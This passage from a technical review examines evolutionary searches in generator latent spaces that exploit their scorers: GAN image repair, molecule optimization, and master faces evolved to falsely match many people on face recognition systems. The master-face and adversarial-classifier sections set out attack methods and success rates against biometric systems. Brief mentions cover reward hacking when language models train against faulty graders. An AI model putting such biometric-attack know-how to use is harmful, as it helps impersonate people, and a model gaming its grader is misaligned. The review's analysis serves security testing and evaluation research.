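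- a realism score from the discriminator, taken from the worst 128-by-128-pixel patch, so that one bad area can't hide among good ones
- a penalty on the squared length of the noise vector

Roziere and colleagues expected both networks to be unreliable on unusual images, so they took the logarithm of any improvement over the zero-noise image but counted losses in full. A gain of 20 points adds only about 3 to the fitness, while a loss of 20 points subtracts 20.

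Searching with the quality score alone produced obvious artifacts, and adding either the realism term or the length penalty removed most of them. With only the length penalty added, small artifacts were still frequent. With only the realism term added, some pictures had slightly more detail and others had artifacts. A length penalty can thus provide much of the benefit of a discriminator in this setting without a second network.

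Without logarithms in the sum, the search mostly raised the realism score, which was easier to increase than quality. The median gain was 99.83 for realism and 4.45 for quality, compared with a median quality gain of about 10 with logarithms. The resulting pictures were blurrier but rarely had artifacts, so exploiting this discriminator's realism score did less visible harm than exploiting the quality score.

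In a blind test, people preferred Tarsier's pictures to the original network's in 75.0% of cases on one dataset (20 images) and 76.7% on another (30 images). These ratings compare the complete method with no search, so the evidence for each separate term is limited to a few example pictures.

### EvolGAN improved images without a realism term

*EvolGAN* (Roziere, Teytaud and colleagues, 2020) used the same quality network, Koncept512, to fix bad GAN images, but with no discriminator in the fitness function. Its search is a (1+1)-evolution strategy, with one parent and one offspring at a time. It starts from a random latent code, repeatedly redraws some of the code's numbers from the latent prior, and keeps the new code if Koncept512 scores its image higher.

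The setting $\alpha$ controls how many numbers in the code change at each step. With $\alpha = 0$, one number changes on average, so the image stays close to the original. With $\alpha = \infty$, all of them change, and the method becomes random search. People then compared the final image with the one from the starting code, without knowing which was which.

| Images | Numbers redrawn per step | Evaluations | Preferred to the original | Ratings |
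|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | all | 300 | 83.7% | 446 |
| Horses | all | 300 | 70.4% | 115 |
| Artworks | all | 300 | 69.2% | 224 |
| Faces | all | 10–80 | 60.4% | 208 |
| FashionGen (clothing) | about one | 40 or 320 | 74.1% | 58 |
| Mountains | about one | 500 | 73.3% | 98 |
| Pokémon | about one | 6,000 | 56.3% | 92 |
| Pokémon | all | 20 | 0% | 24 |

The main results for cats, horses and artworks therefore come from picking the best of 300 random images, not from evolution. Faces improved least of the four kinds of StyleGAN2 image, which Roziere and colleagues attribute to the high quality of the original faces. They tried both extremes on FashionGen, where people preferred the result 74.1% of the time with small changes and 61.4% with random search. Each figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the gap could be chance. *Evolutionary Retrofitting* (2024) reports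 a similar comparison on a generator of 3D cats, using a learned model of image quality to score the images. People with a preference chose the evolved cat 71% of the time and the random-search cat 65% of the time, which is also too close to show which method is better.

Small changes have a clearer advantage in preserving diversity. Roziere and colleagues measured diversity with LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look, averaged over random pairs. The original FashionGen generator scored 0.306. After 40 evaluations, the score was 0.303 with small changes and 0.283 with random search. With small changes, at most about 40 of the 256 latent numbers are expected to change in 40 evaluations, so each result remains a version of its starting image.

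EvolGAN could omit a realism term because its search stays close to the kind of latent codes the generator was trained on. The random-search version samples codes only from the prior, and the other version replaces a few numbers in a code with fresh draws from that prior, so neither drifts outward as CMA-ES does.

Even so, Koncept512 failed badly on Pokémon. It was trained on photographs and gave high scores to dark, almost uniform pictures. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 ordinary samples was enough to find such pictures, and people preferred none of the 24 they rated. A penalty on unusual codes could not have prevented this, because the codes were ordinary. A discriminator might have prevented it if dark pictures were much rarer in the data than in the generator's output.

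The choice of scorer also mattered more than the search. When Roziere and colleagues replaced Koncept512 with AVA, a network that predicts how beautiful people find an image, the preference rates were 47.1% for cats and 55.7% for artworks, neither clearly different from 50%. They suggest that people agree more about blur and brightness than about beauty. *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024) similarly found that people considered evolved images significantly more attractive than random ones when other people had guided the evolution, but not when an automatic aesthetic score had guided it.

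### Decoder uncertainty in a VAE

A VAE has no discriminator, but its decoder can indicate when a code is unfamiliar. Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, run the decoder many times on the same code, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. If these versions agree, the code probably resembles the training data. If they disagree, the decoder is guessing. The measure of disagreement is

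$$M(z) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(x|z,\theta)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(x|z,\theta))\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of one version and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. When all versions make the same vague prediction, the two parts cancel and $M$ is zero. When each version is confident about a different molecule, the average prediction is much more spread out than any single one, and $M$ is large.

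The search can either maximize the weighted sum $S - \alpha M$ or reject codes whose $M$ is above a threshold. Notin and colleagues tested the threshold, which they set from the values of $M$ on training data, for example at the 99th percentile. If every code in a batch exceeded the threshold, their Bayesian optimization took the least uncertain one so that the search could not stall.

One test used SMILES strings and scored molecules on oil solubility, with deductions for those that are hard to make or have large rings. Tripp and colleagues used the same kind of score in their retraining experiments. The table gives the average over ten runs of Bayesian optimization. "Prior" means a threshold on how likely the code is under the latent prior.

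| Search bound | Threshold | Best score | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 4.0 | 22% |
| 5 | prior | 4.2 | 30% |
| 5 | uncertainty | 4.5 | 33% |
| 10 | none | 3.9 | 1% |
| 10 | prior | 2.9 | 3% |
| 10 | uncertainty | 6.6 | 11% |
| 15 | none | 10.3 | 1% |
| 15 | prior | 3.9 | 1% |
| 15 | uncertainty | 27.6 | 5% |

The uncertainty threshold gave the most valid molecules and the best score at every bound. It can do better than the prior threshold because some codes far from the prior still decode properly, and the decoder's versions agree on them. In a second task, which was to find arithmetic expressions that approximate a target, the uncertainty threshold raised the share of valid expressions from 77% to 98%, while the prior threshold gave 76%. These searches used Bayesian optimization, but an evolutionary algorithm could apply the same threshold before scoring a code.

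A valid molecule with a high score can still be useless, so Notin and colleagues also used a decoder that produces only valid molecules, and checked the results with filters for unstable, reactive or impractical compounds. Plain gradient ascent reached a best score of 23.7, but only 1% of its top molecules passed the filters, and the best of those scored 1.2. With the uncertainty threshold, the best score fell to 8.4, but 89% of the top molecules passed, and the best of those scored 7.7. With the prior threshold, 82% passed, but the best of those scored only 3.0.

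### Realistic candidates with the wrong score

A realism term separates candidates that differ in realism. If two candidates have the same $R$, the term adds the same amount to both, and the scorer alone decides between them:

$$\big(S(x_1) + \lambda R\big) - \big(S(x_2) + \lambda R\big) = S(x_1) - S(x_2)$$

If the scorer wrongly prefers $x_1$, no value of $\lambda$ will correct the error. *GARDO* (2025) makes the equivalent point about fine-tuning an image generator's weights to raise a score. A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which keeps the new generator's output close to the original's. *GARDO* shows that when two images are equally likely under the original generator, their relative probability after optimal training with this penalty depends only on their scores.

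Recent fine-tuning experiments fit this analysis, though they change the generator rather than search its inputs. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the KL penalty mainly slows exploitation, since runs with and without it show similar flaws once they reach the same score. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator trained against a fixed scorer produced blurry videos by step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Continued training on real videos prevented the collapse, but over 1,000 steps the score rose from 0.636 to 0.742 while a measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78. Videos with little movement can look realistic, so training on real videos prevented the obvious damage but not this less visible exploit.

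Updating the realism measure during the search may help with distortions that a frozen discriminator misses. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (2024) does this in a VAE's latent space, retraining a critic between batches to distinguish new candidates from real data. The critic still measures only whether a candidate resembles the data, so it can't detect when the main scorer gives a typical candidate the wrong score.

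The evolved fingerprints contain both kinds of error. A discriminator term might have removed the visibly distorted prints, but it would have had less effect on the false matches that the generator's ordinary prints produced before any search. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) describes a search of a GAN's latent space for images that a classifier mislabels or can't assign clearly to one class. A realism term makes such a search more useful to an attacker or a security tester, because it discards broken images and keeps convincing ones that the classifier misclassifies. Someone who wants a good molecule or picture needs to avoid such errors, and so has to improve the scorer or check the results independently.

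## Can one evolved face match many people?

One evolved face can match about 17% of the people in a test set, at a threshold meant to accept one stranger in a thousand. Researchers call these images master faces, by analogy with MasterPrints. Match rates this high occur only on older recognition systems, and only when the system being tested is the one that scored the search. On newer systems, the published master faces do no better than an ordinary stranger's photograph, and searches aimed directly at those systems have found weaker master faces.

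### Faces as points on a sphere

A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, often 128 or 512 of them, called an embedding. The system accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. Training pulls together the embeddings of one person's photographs and pushes apart those of different people. A search for master faces varies the latent code, which is the generator's input, and scores each generated face using its embedding, which is the recognition network's output.

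Most recent systems scale every embedding to a length of 1. All embeddings then lie on a sphere, and the distance $D$ between two of them depends only on the angle $\theta$ between their directions:

$$D^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) gives 1.18 as the distance that corresponds to a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% on newer systems. This means that two strangers fall within an angle of about 72 degrees of each other once in a thousand comparisons. If faces were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, this would happen about once in a trillion comparisons. The much higher observed rate shows that real faces are concentrated in a small part of the sphere.

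### Why one point can match hundreds of people

In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that a master face sits in a dense region of one system's embedding space, within the threshold distance of many people. (This is a different Nguyen from the one who evolved images to fool AlexNet.)

One face can match many people only if their embeddings are somewhat crowded together. At the 72-degree threshold, a master face must have a cosine of at least 0.30 with everyone it matches. If those people's embeddings were all perpendicular, the squared cosines could sum to at most 1, so the master face could match at most ten people. The best face that Shmelkin and colleagues evolved against SphereFace matched about 300 of 1,711 people.

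The crowding can be slight, however. For one point to match hundreds of people at this threshold, the average cosine between those people has to be at least about 0.09, an angle of about 85 degrees. Two people that far apart don't match each other, so the system could easily tell apart people who all match the same master face. This weakens an objection from Terhörst and colleagues, who argue that people clustered around a master face might already be similar enough to match one another.

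The direct evidence for dense regions is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 18 enrolled people around a master face. The people who matched it were close to it, and the others were scattered farther away. This result was almost guaranteed, because a match means that two embeddings are close. The appearance of the faces is better evidence. All eight of their main master faces were male, and fewer than a quarter of the people in the photo collections used for the search were women. When they searched with only the women in one collection, they got female master faces. Many of the faces were also of children or elderly people, who were rare in the data used to train the recognition systems. The researchers think the systems are poor at telling people in these groups apart.

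### Eight searches and five recognition systems

Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues produced the first master faces in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020). They used CMA-ES to search StyleGAN's 512-dimensional latent space and scored each face by its average similarity to everyone in a photo collection. The fingerprint search had counted matches instead, which gave CMA-ES no guidance when no candidate matched anyone. A search of 1,000 generations took less than a day on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

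Using average similarity as the fitness function doesn't necessarily produce the face that matches the most people, because a face can be fairly similar to everyone without being similar enough to match anyone. If the similarity is a cosine, the average is highest at the mean direction of all the embeddings. This pull toward the overall mean may explain why the 2021 study found master faces in dense areas near the border of a cluster, where they matched people of varied ages and both sexes.

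On the system used in the search, the best face from 2020 matched 30% to 35% of new people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the collection that Shmelkin and colleagues also used. Nguyen and colleagues tested two master faces on four systems and two collections. Only four of the 16 combinations gave a higher FMR than normal, and three of those involved the system used in the search.

The 2021 study extended this to eight searches. Five each used one recognition system and one photo collection. The other three each combined two systems, and two of these also combined two collections. The recognition systems used in the searches were DR-GAN and two versions of Inception-ResNet-v2, one trained on the CASIA-WebFace photographs and the other on the larger MS-Celeb set. The researchers used FaceNet and ArcFace only for testing.

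The table gives results for four of the searches, all using LFW, on new people from the same dataset. The "normal" column gives each system's ordinary FMR, in percent, and the other columns give its FMR for the master face.

| System tested | Normal | Evolved on Inception-ResNet (CASIA) | Evolved on Inception-ResNet (MS-Celeb) | Evolved on DR-GAN | Evolved on Inception-ResNet (CASIA) and DR-GAN |
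|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet (CASIA) | 3.3 | 34.7 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 29.7 |
| Inception-ResNet (MS-Celeb) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| DR-GAN | 3.7 | 8.1 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 |
| FaceNet | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| ArcFace | 12.3 | 13.6 | 2.5 | 26.3 | 23.5 |

Each master face matched far more people than an ordinary face did on the system it was evolved on. The first one reached a false match rate (FMR) of 34.7% on that system, compared with 3.3% for an ordinary face. On ArcFace it reached 13.6%, compared with 12.3%, and on a second group of people from LFW it did worse than an ordinary face, at 11.6% compared with 14.3%. The face evolved on the MS-Celeb network was less likely to match than an ordinary face on three of the other four systems.

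The search could also work against two systems at once, and the face in the last column kept most of its success on both. When the two systems scored candidates against different photo collections, the search succeeded mostly on one system, and its success on the other was near zero.

Nguyen and colleagues measured these numbers at a loose threshold, setting each system at its equal error rate, where it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. A system that protects a phone or a bank account would be much stricter. The ArcFace results are especially hard to interpret, since no one would deploy a system that accepts one stranger in eight. *Pairwise Accuracy Is Not Security*, a 2026 technical report by Nazari, measured 99.5% accuracy for ArcFace on LFW, but 95.5% when the faces were cropped and aligned differently. Poor alignment may have weakened ArcFace in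 the 2021 tests too.

Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as a success if the master face's FMR exceeds the normal FMR by any amount. By that lenient criterion, the faces from the five single-system searches succeeded in 9 of 12 tests that used a known photo collection and the system from their own search. They succeeded in 1 of 48 tests when the architecture, the training data and the collection all differed. The paper's individual results give different tallies, 8 of 10 and 3 of 30, but the contrast is still large. In two of the three successes in the second tally, the FMR rose from 0.5% to 1.1% and from 0.3% to 0.6%.

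Unlike the fingerprint researchers, Nguyen and colleagues also tested physical copies. They photographed two master faces from paper prints and a laptop screen, then gave the photographs to two systems that the faces had already fooled. By their count, 19 of 24 tests succeeded. The highest FMR was 20.5%, compared with a normal rate of about 10%. Neither system had software to detect a photograph of a photograph.

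### Nine faces for half a dataset

Shmelkin and colleagues used stricter thresholds and obtained the best-known results. A single face matched more than 20% of people only on Dlib, which they ran at its recommended threshold instead of one chosen for an FMR of 0.1%. For FaceNet and SphereFace, they chose thresholds that gave an FMR of about 0.1%. At that rate, with one photograph per person, a face would match about 0.1% of people by chance. The best faces on these two systems matched about 17% of the test group, roughly 170 times as many.

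To match more people, Shmelkin and colleagues evolved nine faces in sequence. After each search, they removed everyone the new face matched and searched again among the rest. The nine faces matched 63.92% of people on Dlib, 43.82% on FaceNet and 44.15% on SphereFace. Dividing the embeddings into nine clusters and evolving one face for each matched fewer people, between 39.78% and 51.43%.

The nine-face figures count the same 5,749 people that the search used, whereas the single-face figures of 17% and over 20% also held for people left out of the search. Friedlander and colleagues later held people back from the search in tests on the RFW dataset. Their results suggest that counting only new people makes little difference for the older systems. Coverage by nine faces fell by 3.3 percentage points on SphereFace and 2.6 on FaceNet, and rose slightly on Dlib. However, those tests used much looser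 thresholds, with an FMR of about 4%.

Shmelkin and colleagues noticed that the faces they evolved tended to look old. Older white men are only the third most common group in LFW, but they vary less than younger white men, so one face can match more of them. After each search, the researchers removed the people already matched, so later searches produced faces of other ages and ethnicities.

A master face doesn't have to look like a typical member of a group, so its appearance is a poor guide to whom it will match. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) recreated the FaceNet test with a different method that starts from a chosen photograph, in this case one of Albert Einstein. The method produced nine nearly identical pictures of him that matched different people, and the paper describes their coverage as state of the art.

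### The published faces on newer systems

Terhörst and colleagues took the face images printed in the papers by Nguyen's and Shmelkin's teams and tested whether they would work on six newer systems: ArcFace, CurricularFace, MagFace, QMagFace and two versions of ElasticFace. They used three datasets, including all of LFW.

At an FMR of 0.1%, a published face matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, whereas the earlier work had reported 17% to 22%. An ordinary stranger's photograph would match about 0.1% of single photographs, and somewhat more people if each person had several photographs in the dataset. The full distribution of similarity scores also looked almost the same for master faces as for ordinary strangers.

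The upper figure of 0.31% is doubtful. On the dataset that produced it, the same faces matched only 0.19% of people at an FMR of 1%, and a stricter threshold can't add matches. The highest figure from the other two datasets is 0.20%, so correcting the error probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

Both teams had used people from LFW in their searches, but their master faces did not do clearly better on LFW than on the other two datasets. This suggests that the faces failed because the recognition system changed, rather than because the people were unfamiliar. Terhörst and colleagues conclude that master faces exploit regions where one particular system separates people badly.

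They did not evolve any faces against the newer systems, so their experiment shows that old master faces fail on new systems, but not whether a new search would succeed. They also did not check whether their images, copied from the papers, still worked on the original systems.

### The capacity argument

To address future systems, Terhörst and colleagues made a theoretical argument. Suppose a system separates people perfectly, so that no two people's embeddings are within the threshold distance $r$ of each other. The capacity $N$ is the largest number of people who fit on the sphere under this rule. The maximum coverage $\overline{N}$ is the largest number who can lie within distance $r$ of one master face, still without matching each other. The share that a master face can match is then at most

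$$\eta = \frac{\overline{N}}{N}$$

With a threshold of 0.4, this share is 12.5% in two dimensions and 7.5% in three. Terhörst and colleagues computed both quantities for 3 to 10 dimensions and fitted formulas to the results. In these formulas, capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while coverage grows only with the cube of that number. For 512 dimensions and a threshold of 1.18, the formulas give a capacity of about $10^{106}$ people and a coverage of about 4.5 million, so the share is practically zero.

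Going from 10 dimensions to 512 is a long extrapolation, and Terhörst and colleagues recommend using the formulas only for a rough idea of the magnitudes. The coverage formula gives too low a number at 512 dimensions. If we place people one at a time, each exactly at the threshold distance from the master face, each person blocks only about one twenty-millionth of the available positions, so at least 20 million people fit. Coverage is probably still a tiny fraction of capacity, because the same reasoning gives a capacity of at least a trillion.

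Perfect separation is also a strong assumption. A system with an FMR of 0.1% doesn't achieve it, and master faces exist because of the false matches that the assumption rules out.

A system could separate all 5,749 people in LFW perfectly and still place them around a single point that matches everyone, because 4.5 million people could surround one master face. The ratio $\eta$ limits how many people a master face can match only if people are spread evenly over the entire capacity of the sphere. The argument therefore gives a reason to train systems that spread people evenly, but it doesn't show that more accurate systems will do so.

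### Searches aimed at newer systems

Later in 2022, Friedlander and colleagues evolved sets of nine faces directly against MagFace and the two versions of ElasticFace. At a false match rate of about 0.1% on LFW, the best sets covered 8.63% of people on MagFace and 7.32% and 6.42% on the ElasticFace systems.

Nine ordinary faces would match about 0.9% of people by chance. The sets evolved against the newer systems matched seven to ten times as many, compared with nearly 50 times as many for FaceNet and SphereFace. The newer systems were much harder to exploit, but the search still found weaknesses in them. These figures again count the people used in the search.

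The RFW experiment included new people but used looser thresholds, with FMRs of about 0.4% for MagFace and 0.3% for ElasticFace. The table shows the results with the Success Predictor. The last column assumes nine independent comparisons.

| System | People in the search | New people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 22.58% | 14.69% | 3.5% |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 13.24% | 6.22% | 2.7% |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 14.93% | 6.93% | 2.7% |

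On new people, the faces matched two to four times as many as expected by chance. They lost between a third and a little over half of their coverage, while faces evolved against the older systems lost almost none. Much of what the search found in the newer systems was evidently specific to the people in its data. Neither experiment used both a strict threshold and new people, so the success rate of a new search under realistic conditions remains uncertain.

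Friedlander and colleagues also evolved three-dimensional faces, using StyleGAN2 and a second network that estimates depth from a picture. Up to nine of these faces together matched 45.69% of the people in the dataset on one 3D recognition system and 50.86% on another. The dataset had only 116 people, and the search used all of them.

### Tests from 2026

Nazari's technical report adds a reason to distrust any single coverage figure, because its results depended heavily on how the threshold was rounded. Nazari searched for embeddings directly, without a generator, and then adjusted the pixels of an image to approach each embedding. On CosFace, a system of the same kind as ArcFace, nine embeddings covered 24.6% of the people in LFW when the threshold was rounded toward the permissive side of the 0.1% target. Rounding toward the strict side gave 0.23%, or about 13 people.

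The gap is so large because the standard LFW test sets thresholds on ten small groups of comparisons. Each group has 300 pairs of different people, so one false match gives an FMR of 0.33%. The strict threshold allowed no false matches, and the permissive one allowed about 0.3%. A threshold described as "about 0.1%" on LFW could be either. Shmelkin, Friedlander and colleagues don't say how they rounded theirs, so part of the difference between systems and studies may come from this choice.

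Face alignment mattered as much. With the strict threshold, changing how the software cropped and aligned the faces raised CosFace's coverage from 0.23% to 47.2%, while its ordinary accuracy rose only from 99.58% to 99.65%. Nazari doesn't establish why. Coverage was measured on the same people used in the search, and most of the figures are for embeddings rather than images. In the most vulnerable set-up, the images kept 88% to 97% of the embeddings' coverage.

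In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) accept that earlier master faces are no better than ordinary strangers' faces on unknown modern systems. They attribute part of this weakness to searching a generator's latent space, which often misses the best solutions. Their attack instead looks for a set of embeddings that together match as many people as possible, then reconstructs faces from them. It assumes that the attacker can query the commercial recognition service the target uses, so they test a modern system under conditions closer to Friedlander and colleagues' than to Terhörst and colleagues'.

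With 5 to 30 attempts, these faces succeeded 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as ordinary faces at an FMR of 0.01%, and 1.75 to 9.50 times as often at 0.001%. The absolute success rates are still low. At an FMR of 0.01%, thirty ordinary faces would succeed against about 0.3% of accounts, and even the largest improvement would raise this to about 2.4%.

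## What does success on a second scorer show?

Almost any working search raises the score it maximizes, so a high score is weak evidence that the result is good. A common check is to rate the result with a second scorer that the search didn't use. If the second score also improves, either the result has the quality that both scorers are meant to measure or both scorers share an error, and the second score alone isn't enough to determine which.

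### The transfer ratio

Call the scorer used in the search A and the other one B. Both rate a set of evolved objects and a set of unevolved samples from the same generator. The unevolved samples are needed because a generator can score unusually high on B before any search, as the fingerprint GANs did when their random prints matched strangers twice as often as real ones. The transfer ratio is the gain on B divided by the gain on A:

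$$T = \frac{B_{\text{evolved}} - B_{\text{unevolved}}}{A_{\text{evolved}} - A_{\text{unevolved}}}$$

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, rate pictures of starfish from 0 to 100. Unevolved pictures average 20 on A and 35 on B, and pictures evolved to score well on A average 90 on A and 49 on B. The gain is 14 points on B and 70 on A, a ratio of 0.2. Comparing only the evolved pictures' scores, 49 and 90, would suggest that more than half of the success carried over.

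The ratio also depends on each scorer's scale. Suppose the scores of unevolved pictures have a standard deviation of 20 on A and 8 on B. The gains are then 3.5 standard deviations on A and 1.75 on B, which gives a ratio of 0.5. Scorers with different scales need this conversion before their gains can be compared. Two fingerprint matchers set to the same false match rate (FMR) can share a scale, the percentage of people matched. At an FMR of 0.1%, with the chance rate of 1.2% as the baseline for both, the ratio between VeriFinger and Bozorth3 was about 0.2 for the capacitive print and about 2 for the rolled one.

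A ratio from a single evolved object is unreliable because B may score that object too high or too low. A stable average requires several independent searches.

### When the gain doesn't carry over

A low ratio suggests that the search exploited A, but B could also be wrong or measure something else. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, searched over the random noise that an image generator starts from. When they chose pictures for a high aesthetic score, the average CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, fell from 0.71 to 0.69. When they chose for CLIP, the aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.68. They describe this as overfitting to each scorer's biases. But both scorers could be right, because an attractive picture that ignores part of its caption deserves a high aesthetic score and a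 low CLIP score.

B can also be too coarse to register an improvement. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to rate pictures from 1 to 10, and several candidates tied for the highest score on more than 80% of captions. A noisy scorer has a similar problem. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains models against deliberately faulty scorers and measures the results with an exact check. A scorer that misreads each of ten features 15% of the time makes at least one mistake in about 80% of cases. As the noise increased, these scorers' ratings of the models trained against them fell faster than the models' true performance.

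A constant gap between two scorers doesn't indicate an exploit either. In the same study, a language model used as a judge gave an average score of 0.884 before training, when the true value was 0.731. The researchers expected training to exploit the inflated scores, but they found no measurable harm. Subtracting each scorer's baseline removes a constant gap, but it can't correct a scorer that overrates only certain objects.

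Before relying on B, it helps to check that it gives higher scores to objects already known to be good. A separate search that maximizes B also shows how far its score can rise with this generator. If even that search barely raises B, a low ratio is weak evidence about A.

### When it does

A simple model shows why a high ratio can mislead. Treat A's score as the sum of the object's real quality, an error that B shares, and an error that only A makes. B's score has the same first two parts and a private error of its own. Suppose that the parts are independent and normally distributed among the generator's ordinary samples, and that the search picks whichever samples score highest on A. The expected gain then divides among the three parts of A's score in proportion to their variances:

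$$T = \frac{V_{\text{quality}} + V_{\text{shared}}}{V_{\text{quality}} + V_{\text{shared}} + V_{\text{private}}}$$

The variances in this table are invented.

| Quality | Shared error | A's private error | Transfer ratio | Share of A's gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% |

All three cases have the same transfer ratio, but the real gain ranges from half of the apparent gain to none of it. The ratio equals the real share of the gain only when the scorers have no errors in common. Scorers that learned from the same data, have the same architecture or rely on the same features are likely to share errors, and any one of these similarities can let an exploit of one scorer also raise the other's score.

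The last row describes a master fingerprint. No real finger belongs to many people, so every match beyond one person is an error. If the print also works on a second matcher, that shows a weakness the two matchers share rather than any real quality in the print. VeriFinger and Bozorth3 may share such a weakness because both rely on minutiae. Master faces mostly fail on recognition systems that were not used in the search, so the weaknesses they exploit are largely specific to the systems that were. Shared weaknesses matter to a security tester because one fake could work against several products.

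The model also predicts a ratio below 1 for an ordinary search. When A makes errors that B doesn't share, the objects with the highest A scores include some that A overrates, and B will on average rate those lower. A fair test therefore compares the observed ratio with the ratio expected from how much the scorers disagree on ordinary objects. A dispute about molecules centered on this comparison.

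### Control classifiers for molecules

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether searches for drug molecules exploit the classifier that guides them. They used public data on three drug targets: EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2. For each target, they divided the known molecules into two halves with the same ratio of active to inactive molecules, and trained three classifiers to predict activity:

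- The optimization classifier learned from the first half and guided the search.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that voted "active". The three classifiers shared a design and a type of chemical fingerprint, a list of 1,024 bits that records which small structures a molecule contains. If the optimization classifier rates a molecule highly but its model-control score is low, this suggests that the high rating comes from a quirk of that particular forest. A low data-control score can also come from a quirk of the molecules in the first half of the data.

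Three optimizers each ran ten times per target. The first was a genetic algorithm that edits the atoms and bonds of molecules directly. The second used a network that generates SMILES strings and repeatedly retrained it on its own best outputs. Only the third, Multiple Swarm Optimization, counts as LVE, because it moves several swarms of particles through the latent space of CDDD, a network that converts latent codes into SMILES strings.

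The optimization score rose faster than both control scores for every target and optimizer. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, the gap was larger for the data control, whose score sometimes levelled off or fell while the optimization score kept rising. The new molecules also resembled the first half of the data more than the second. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting biases of the model and its training data.

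### Did the search cause the gap?

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, questioned the assumption behind this conclusion. The three classifiers had similar overall accuracy, but nobody had checked whether they gave their highest scores to the same ordinary molecules.

Langevin and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset before training the classifiers. They expanded this sample tenfold with close chemical variants, which they could do because they needed only the classifiers' scores, not the molecules' true activity. For the molecules that the optimization classifier rated highest, the data-control score differed from the optimization score by about 0.3 on average. On EGFR, even the best-rated held-out molecules had optimization scores of only 0.5 to 0.6, and their data-control scores were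 below 0.2. A search that picked molecules like these would show a large gap between the two scores even if it did not exploit the optimization classifier.

They then estimated how large a gap to expect during the original searches. For each optimization score a search reached, they drew control scores from held-out molecules with a similar optimization score. This gave a range that should contain 95% of the control scores if the searches had done nothing unusual. The observed control scores never fell below this range. On EGFR and DRD2, the top held-out molecules, like those from the searches, resembled the first half of the data more than the second.

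This test is lenient because the range describes individual molecules, while the observed scores are averages over many molecules, and averages vary much less. An average can be well below its expected value and still fall inside the range for individuals. Comparison with ordinary molecules also becomes impossible once the molecules a search finds score higher than any of them. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out exploitation.

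In their second experiment, they tested whether the gap appears when the classifiers agree from the start. For a new target, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For JAK2, they kept the data but doubled the number of trees to 200 and required at least three training molecules in each final branch instead of one, which makes a forest less sensitive to individual examples. They also started the searches from held-out molecules of the same kind as the training data, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large chemical database. With the same three optimizers, the optimization and control scores now stayed close.

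Langevin and colleagues therefore attribute the problem more to the classifiers, which had too little good data, than to the optimizers. In the original datasets, only 40 of 842 molecules were active for EGFR, 140 of 667 for JAK2 and 59 of 842 for DRD2. Their explanation is plausible, but the new tests changed both the starting molecules and the classifiers, so either change may have helped. The two ALDH1 classifiers also learned from nearly matching sets of molecules, which makes them agree more often, partly because they share more errors. Close scores on ALDH1 are therefore weaker evidence of real activity than they appear.

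Under either explanation, the optimization score overstated how promising the molecules were. If the optimizer causes the gap, stopping the search earlier should help. If the classifiers disagree about ordinary molecules, the designer needs more data or a better model, and can discover the disagreement before searching.

### Auditing, stopping and ensembles

A second scorer provides the cleanest evidence when it rates only the final result, because the designer then can't adjust the search to suit it, even by accident. Rawal and colleagues therefore use one scorer to select pictures and another to evaluate them, and warn that using the same model for both risks overfitting to the metric.

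Renz and colleagues recommend stopping the search when the control scores no longer rise. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) shows the value of such monitoring in training language models to solve math problems. A small model graded the answers during training, and GPT-4o graded the answers to 1,000 problems at each checkpoint. After about 450 training steps, the small model's scores diverged from GPT-4o's, which later fell steeply. Stopping training near that point would have avoided most of the decline.

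Early stopping has two drawbacks. Langevin and colleagues point out that a data control takes much of the data from the classifier that guides the search. With 40 active molecules for EGFR, an even split leaves each classifier about 20 to train on. Choosing the stopping point also favors moments when the second scorer happens to score too high. This selects for the scorer's errors much less strongly than a full search would, but the score at that point is no longer an independent check, so the final result needs a third scorer.

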